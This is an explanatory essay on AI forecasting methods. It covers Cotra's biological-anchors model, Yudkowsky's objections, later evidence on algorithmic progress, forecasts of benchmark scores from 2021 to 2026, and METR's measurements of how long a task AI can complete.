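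Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. In 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2023, and he has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. A factor of 2,000 is about 11 doublings, so if computing power doubles every two years, the difference between the two estimates alone would move a forecast by about 22 years.

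Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thought such forecasts gave dates that were too early because they left out the computation needed to find the right program. In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra said that a computer as powerful as the brain still needs software that makes it behave like a brain. Developers now produce that software by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished model. *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that training GPT-3 would take tens to hundreds of years on the kind of computer that runs it.

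In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model and warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". The draft still became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s.

### Why Cotra and Karnofsky tracked computing power

Cotra had heard experts extrapolate from AI's abilities to very different dates. Some said AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so the rest would take a thousand years. Others said it had already mastered vision, hearing and language, so only a couple of years of work remained. She thought anyone who took all these views seriously would be more uncertain than someone who compared AI with the brain.

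Karnofsky gave another reason not to rely on how impressive AI looks. If AI matched insects first, then mice, then monkeys and finally people, it might show few signs of being able to do science until shortly before it could. He compared the problem to January 2020, when hospitals were not yet overflowing with COVID-19 patients, but anyone who extrapolated the growth in cases could see that they might be soon.

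Karnofsky used computing power to forecast AI much as case counts are used to forecast an epidemic. By Cotra's estimates, large AI models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse's. *Forecasting transformative AI* argued that this could explain both why AI had seemed so limited and why it might still become transformative within decades.

Computing power also seemed to account for most of the progress. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary of Cotra's draft, says that training compute had grown about 10 billion-fold since 2010, while the measured efficiency of algorithms had risen only 44-fold since 2012. Cotra still had to guess how much computing power would be enough for transformative AI.

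### How much computation might be enough

Cotra started from a colleague's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The estimate assumes that each synapse, a connection between brain cells, fires about once a second and does between one and ten calculations each time. The brain has about a thousand synapses for every cell, so activity inside the cells would matter only if each cell did over a thousand times as many calculations as a synapse. Some critics think the brain does much more computation than this.

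Human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. Cameras, for example, are still worse than eyes in several ways. Cotra therefore guessed that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need to be ten times the size of the brain, or 10¹⁶ calculations per second of thought.

To estimate how much computation training would take, Cotra also needed the number of examples and the length of each one. She called this length the effective horizon, meaning how long a model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A language model gets feedback after every word, but a program learning the video game *StarCraft* may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses.

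training compute = calculations per second of thought × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose the model performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and needs 10¹⁴ examples, each lasting 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours. Training then takes 10¹⁶ × 30,000 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ calculations. If feedback came after 30 seconds instead, training would take a thousandth as many calculations.

Nobody knew the right horizon, so Cotra used three ranges. She added three other comparisons with biology and weighted each of the six "anchors" by how likely she thought it was to be right. Epoch AI lists the central estimates.

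| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Calculations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples last up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
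| Long horizon | Examples last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Developers must repeat all the computation in our ancestors' brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The lifetime estimate is much higher than the roughly 10²⁴ calculations a brain would do in 30 years at 10¹⁵ a second. Cotra raised the figure partly because machines learn less efficiently than people, and partly because someone could already have paid for a training run that small. She gave little weight to the idea that transformative AI would cost only a million dollars, since nobody had built it. People who expected transformative AI within five years objected that this practically ruled out their view in advance.

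Filan asked how much the weights mattered. Equal weights gave a similar probability over the next 30 years but quite different probabilities over the next five or ten, the period that mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

The horizon was also open to dispute. Karnofsky pointed out that a model can learn to write a good next sentence and then write an essay by repeating that step. If the most important work can be broken into short steps like this, developers may never need to train a model on months-long examples.

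### From a quantity of computation to a date

A simplified version of Cotra's calculation shows how these estimates become dates. It uses round figures close to hers:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years, from $1 billion in 2025 to about $1 trillion in 2050, roughly 1% of the largest country's GDP. It then stops rising.
- Better methods halve the computation needed every 2.5 years.

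Together, these shrink the gap between the number of calculations developers can afford and the number a training run requires by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 every 2.5 years. Suppose developers can afford 10²⁶ calculations in 2025. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ with the methods of 2020. Better methods cut that to 7.5 × 10³³ by 2025, which is still 75 million times what developers can afford. Since 8^8.7 is roughly 75 million, closing the gap takes about 8.7 periods of 2.5 years, or about 22 years, so the training run becomes affordable in about 2047.

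The same calculation gives a date for each anchor. The probability that transformative AI will be affordable by a given date is the total weight of the anchors whose dates fall on or before it.

| Anchor | Affordable in about | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 20% |
| Genome | 2043 | 30% |
| Medium horizon | 2047 | 60% |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 80% |
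| Evolution | 2072 | 90% |

In the full calculation, Cotra gave each anchor a wide range of possible requirements, so the probability rises smoothly instead of in steps. She also assumed that improvements in hardware and methods will eventually level off. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

Cotra changed some of the inputs during the interview with Filan. Doubling spending every year instead of every 2.5 years raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 only from 20% to 25%. Starting with a budget of $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the chance within five years from 3% to 10%. She said algorithmic progress was probably the least certain of the three trends.

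### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about human-level AI since the 1990s, thought the whole approach was unsound. His essay is a dialogue in which he argues with imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky says that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building AI
- how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge

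Available computing power is the only thing forecasters can graph well. Yudkowsky compares their reliance on it to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He also points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks AI will differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy, so he considers the brain's total computation irrelevant.

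Cotra had allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that new methods do more than steadily reduce the amount of computation needed. He calculated that, at Cotra's rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times as much computing power as it used. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with several layers, and they could not have used the extra computing power to build anything like GPT-3.

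He also thought that an estimate based on today's methods is more likely to be too high than too low, because researchers rarely forget how to do things. Widening the range does not fix this if its centre is too high.

Yudkowsky's last complaint was that Cotra's median was 30 years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years in the future. Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's adjustable inputs had let the forecast produce a date that sounded reasonable.

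### An upper limit or a best guess

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of this criticism misunderstands the purpose of the calculation. Training one enormous model by trial and error is a crude and expensive way to build AI. If developers will be able to afford it by a certain year, they will probably have found some way to build transformative AI by then, perhaps a much cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take.

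Cotra wrote much the same in the 2020 draft, which includes a section on what would happen if AI came from a different method. She expected the calculation to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because a lack of suitable training data or time for testing could cause delays. She expected it to underestimate the chance for dates around 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then.

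This reply works well for the upper limit but less well for the median. Cotra thought the delays and the undiscovered shortcuts roughly cancelled out, so she treated 2050 as a central estimate. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to doubt that they cancel.

Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if it had reached insect-like ability at about the power consumption of an insect's brain. He thought the equivalent conditions roughly held for computation.

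He also thought Moravec's forecast was impressive. In 1988 most people assumed human-level AI was nowhere near. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, the range Karnofsky inferred from Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec was 15 to 30 years too early, but probably still closer than those who ignored the question. In response to Platt's joke, Karnofsky noted that his own median was 40 years away and that he knew people who had read the same draft and expected transformative AI within 15 years.

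### Birds and aircraft engines

Yudkowsky and Cotra disagreed about whether computing power or knowledge was holding AI back. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses a comparison with early aviation to argue that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. He argues that evolution tends to produce complicated designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work nearly as well.

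Kokotajlo compared building AI to building aircraft, which needed an engine that produced enough power for its weight but did not need feathers or wings that fold and flap. In his comparison, computing power is the engine, and most of the brain's intricate structure may be as unnecessary as feathers. He therefore took the lifetime anchor more seriously than Cotra, who gave it only 5%.

The comparison also partly supports Yudkowsky. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers studied birds at length and used what they learned to develop simple models of lift. They tested these models in wind tunnels and built new kinds of glider before they built a powered aircraft. Someone who tracked only engine power might have guessed roughly when flight would become possible, but the aircraft also needed a good wing to fly.

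### How Cotra's inputs turned out

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, checks Cotra's inputs against several years of later data. Its figures come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used data and projections from Epoch AI. Crox was assessing Tom Davidson's later version of the forecast, but Alexander says most of the results apply to Cotra's too.

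Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, so the forecast largely anticipated the boom in data centres. It omitted the length of training runs, a smaller factor. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power used in the largest runs is growing about 3.6-fold a year. This estimate is slightly below the long-run rate since 2010, partly because it includes projections for the next few years.

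The main error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient. Cotra and Davidson expected computing power and algorithmic progress together to yield a 3.6-fold improvement each year, but the actual figure was 10.7. Over five years, that compounds to an improvement of about 140,000-fold instead of the expected 600-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

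*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates of algorithmic progress that are also well above Cotra's figure. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. A study of the prices of open models found a threefold gain, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed fourfold.

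Cotra had relied mainly on one study of six image-recognition models. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can directly optimise for a fixed test, but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. Alexander says later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

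The simplified calculation above shows how much this matters. The table varies only the rate of algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards and keeps the medium-horizon anchor.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain each year | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption (halving every 2.5 years) | 1.3-fold | 2047 |
| The image-recognition study, unadjusted | 1.7-fold | 2041 |
| Later measurements | 3-fold | 2033 |

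The error moves the date by about 13 years, of which six come from Cotra's adjustment to the study and most of the rest from the study itself. If computing power also grows 3.6-fold a year, the date becomes 2031. Crox got a similar date, 2030, by putting all of Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model. Davidson had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research.

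Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the input she had researched least. Alexander recalls that the blogger Nostalgebraist called it a weak point at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought progress would be faster than Cotra assumed. He also complained that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the trends instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

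Yudkowsky was right that knowledge was the hard part to graph and that the forecast would be too late, though not quite for the reason he emphasised. Alexander thinks that no new method has yet overturned the approach Cotra assumed, and that reasoning models, the biggest change since 2020, were too small a break to count. Yudkowsky also guessed that the GPT design, scaled up with 2021 training techniques, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. AI models are now far more capable than that, but developers have changed how they train them, so their progress doesn't directly test his guess.

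Some newer evidence supports his claim that knowledge and computing power are hard to separate. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT, found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that save more as training runs get larger. Innovations that help equally at every size account for less than 10% of the gains. If spending on computing power stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too. A forecaster who extends the two trends separately could therefore be wrong about both.

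The 2030 date is a new forecast, so it is not yet evidence that the corrected model works. The amount of computation that transformative AI needs is still a guess. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how little computation developers need to repeat something AI has already done, and nobody has yet trained a transformative model to use as a baseline.

The guess matters less when progress is fast. If transformative AI needs a thousand times more computation than expected, it arrives about eight years later at the rates in the simplified example, but only three years later at 10.7-fold a year. But if developers reach a point where they can no longer increase their spending before transformative AI arrives, an error in the threshold could again delay the date by many years.

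## Forecasts of benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

A forecast of transformative AI can take decades to check, but a forecast of next year's benchmark score can be checked in a year. Since 2021, several groups have published such forecasts and compared them with the results. Most of the inaccurate forecasts were too low. In some cases, developers found a new method after the forecast was made, and failing to anticipate new methods is a weakness of extrapolation. In others, the forecasters expected less progress than existing trends and methods implied, so extrapolating would have made their forecasts more accurate.

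### How scores rise

A benchmark score must lie between 0% and 100%, so extrapolating scores with a straight line eventually fails near both limits. When every model gets nearly every question wrong, the line is flat and predicts no improvement. Once scores start rising, the line eventually passes 100%.

It usually works better to extend the log-odds of the score:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

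Here *p* is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, and going from 10% to 20% raises them by 0.81, so the two gains represent similar amounts of progress. Going from 10% to 12% raises them by only 0.20. If the log-odds rise steadily, the score follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%. The table shows a benchmark on which the log-odds rise by 2.2 a year.

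| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Progress is equally fast throughout, but it is clearly visible in the score only between years 2 and 4. In year 1 the score is too low to reveal a trend. By year 5 the benchmark has saturated, meaning that the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores can't be used to rank them. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, on which the same models score close to zero, and forecasters again have no trend to extrapolate.

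### From 7% to 95% on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. The hardest was MATH, a set of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, and the best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out. The researchers who created MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger. They wrote that if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms.

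The Hypermind forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. They thought a score above 20% in the first year was extremely unlikely. On 30 June 2022, the day the first question closed, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. It scored 50.3%, close to the forecast for June 2025. The best score before Minerva was below the 12.7% forecast for June 2022.

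New methods explain most of this miss. Minerva wrote out its working step by step and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Nobody had reported MATH results using either technique when the contest began. The benchmark's creators were right that progress would take better algorithms, but these arrived within 18 months.

The contest's other results were less surprising. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, the forecast was 57% and the result was 68%. On a test of recognising images altered to fool the model, the forecast was 70%, about four points too high.

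Forecasters did better once they knew about Minerva. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) evaluated a second round of forecasts, including his own, for June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so his medians were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

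Steinhardt had listed ways models might improve on MATH and estimated how many points each would add. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 set the record. He estimated that about 11 points of the gain came from GPT-4's size, training data and better use of computing power, and another 8 from training it to write out its answers in steps. He had anticipated most of this, though he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data.

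Hypermind's forecasters did much worse on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%, so the forecast was too cautious even without any new method. A participant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had anchored less informed forecasters to low numbers. In the first contest, the site had also limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some of them look more certain than they were.

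Benchmark scores also depend on what the rules allow. A few weeks after the second round closed, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether that result should count, because a program can try a thousand possible answers to a problem meant to test reasoning. Counting it raised the score on a trend plot by nearly 15 percentage points.

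### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made predictions on topics from pandemics to AI. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

At first, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score on MATH in 2024 would exceed 55%. According to Steinhardt, they had failed to predict Minerva, which came within five points of that threshold in 2022. They later raised their forecasts. The AI experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their range was narrower. They gave a 5% chance of a score above 95%, while he gave the same chance of a score above 97.5%. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by the start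 of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. By then OpenAI had released its first reasoning models.

The organisers reviewed the tournament's first results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* They list the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
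|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. For 2024, the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was.

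Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants beat neither a rule that extended the current trend nor one that predicted no change. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This is encouraging for extrapolation, but less so for AI than it seems. The two rules did well partly because many of the questions, unlike those about MATH scores, concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

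Both groups also underestimated spending on training runs, which is a driver of progress. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. The blog's own 2023 guess was that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who expect so little spending will tend to predict low scores, even if they are right about how spending affects scores.

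### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict benchmark scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers from 421 people. Most of those who worked in AI had five years of experience or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Cotra, who wrote the best-known brain-based forecast, came third.

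| Benchmark | Tasks | Score before the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended AI research problems | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

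RE-Bench scores use a scale on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is the level that human experts reached, so they are not percentages.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, but the timing of the survey helped. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the record from 2% to 24%. In log-odds, that gain was about three and a half times the gain over all of 2025. Someone forecasting a month earlier would have had to predict o3 as well. The AI Digest respondents could start from o3's score and only had to judge how far developers would take an existing method.

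Cybench had the largest forecast error. Epoch AI's reviewer read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found two likely causes, neither related to a new method. Some respondents expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at the test suggests skill at real cyberattacks.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Respondents reasoned that companies trained their models with this benchmark in mind, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the sigmoid. The reviewer agreed with both points and was puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. Probably only 5–10% of the questions contain mistakes, and the models Epoch AI tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

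A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated best possible results on its seven problems. The 1.13 is a little uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and two other leading models had not been tested.

### FrontierMath in 2026

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

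In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel whose members include highly cited AI scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but his figure for 2026 was lower than the AI Digest respondents had expected for the end of 2025. The best score reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and models scored 53% at the end of 2025.

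Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between what the old and new paces implied. The faster pace continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The FrontierMath scores show how much both points matter. The table extrapolates from the December 2025 score of 40.7% to September 2026, using a trend that starts either just after o3, at 24%, or just before it, at 2%.

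| Start of trend | Straight line | Constant rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| After o3 (24%) | 53% | 55% |
| Before o3 (2%) | 70% | 91% |

Only the forecast that uses log-odds and counts o3 as part of the trend comes near the actual 94%. Each trend has just two points, and the best one is easy to pick in hindsight. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could reasonably have treated o3 as a one-off, but that would have amounted to assuming that developers would find nothing comparable in the following year.

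Experts can also misjudge the ceiling of a benchmark. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that one of the organization's researchers, Greg Burnham, had declared the classic reasoning benchmarks dead by May 2026. He wrote that their replacements would have to give up at least one familiar feature, such as short tasks, easy grading or questions on which human experts still beat AI.

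At least one forecaster besides Todd has fallen behind. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews predictions from mid-January and reports that one, about the length of software tasks AI could do, already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

Some AI forecasts, however, have been too high. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which Open Philanthropy cites, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* includes some plainly overoptimistic forecasts. Aidan McLau, for instance, gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI did not publish an AI-generated solution to one until September 2026.

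### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Because each benchmark is useful for only a few years, a long trend has to combine several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a formula that gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and it is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions.

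The method works because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model has been tested only on easy benchmarks, a new one only on hard benchmarks, and a third on some of each. The third model's results show how much harder the hard benchmarks are, which makes it possible to compare the other two models. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

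The units are arbitrary. The researchers set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula contains no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a benchmark with a slope of 4 gains 2.2 in log-odds each year and, like the benchmark in the first table, goes from 10% to 90% in two years.

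Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. The increase from late 2025 would be much larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the faster pace that Todd describes lasts, models will reach that level sooner. The researchers call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend or what might slow it.

A single capability score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet. A combined scale is therefore least useful for tests that current models can barely do, though it still provides a trend where a single benchmark would not.

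### What a score says about ability

Even a perfect forecast of a score would leave the harder problem of predicting what an AI system with that score could do. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that a trend that has been steady for years will often stay steady for another year or two, but says that people usually want to know what the system will be able to do when it reaches a given score. The page's example is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Developers can project perplexity forward, but nobody could have said, before building a model and trying it, what level of perplexity goes with what level of skill at chess.

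Perplexity is an especially difficult case because it is so remote from any particular task. A MATH score at least measures how many contest problems of a certain kind a model can solve. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scale closely tracks the length of task a model can complete, a measure with no upper limit. On that basis, 4.4 on the scale corresponds to tasks of about 17 weeks. But they derived the relationship from existing models, which could not complete tasks nearly that long, so the conversion is itself an extrapolation.

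A model that beats human experts on a benchmark may still be unable to automate their jobs. The best RE-Bench result in 2025 was above the level of human experts, but Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once.

Scores can also lead forecasters to expect too little. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical insights. Partly for that reason, he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had put the date at about 2054.

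The AI Digest respondents predicted most benchmark scores fairly well but had similar trouble forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but many also underestimated growth, assuming that revenue would double or triple in a year when it grew 4.8-fold.

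People can therefore agree about future scores and still disagree by decades about transformative AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland expected human-level AI in about 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away, largely because he considers benchmarks a weaker guide to real ability. The survey's scores can't show which view is right, because respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

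## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI in hours of skilled human work, which avoids the ceiling on benchmark scores. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The article also says that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

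### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals with about five years of experience made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
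| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a trading program for graphics chips, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR calls it a two-hour task. If there are no usable times, a researcher estimates the length.

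Each AI system then attempts every task several times, typically eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

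Suppose a system passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 1 hour and *β* = 1 fits these results exactly, so the 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), or 15 minutes. In the real data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than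 by an experienced employee.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to less than four

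Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, about 200 times as long. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would reach a working month after 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years, in the second half of 2029. Their own estimate ranged from late 2028 to early 2031. They expected AI to be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and also held for real software work.

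METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, but an exponential fitted the data much better. It saw no slowdown, so it had no basis for estimating a sigmoid, though some forecasters expect a slowdown.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the test to 228 tasks and re-estimated the length of tasks that 14 models can complete. The estimated doubling time since 2019 did not change, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

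Part of this change came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes, while that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose from 138 minutes to 214 minutes. This raised the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's from 16 to 59 and shortened the doubling time between them from about 5.2 months to 3.6 months, although neither model had changed. METR thinks difficulty is probably distributed slightly differently across the new tasks than across the old ones.

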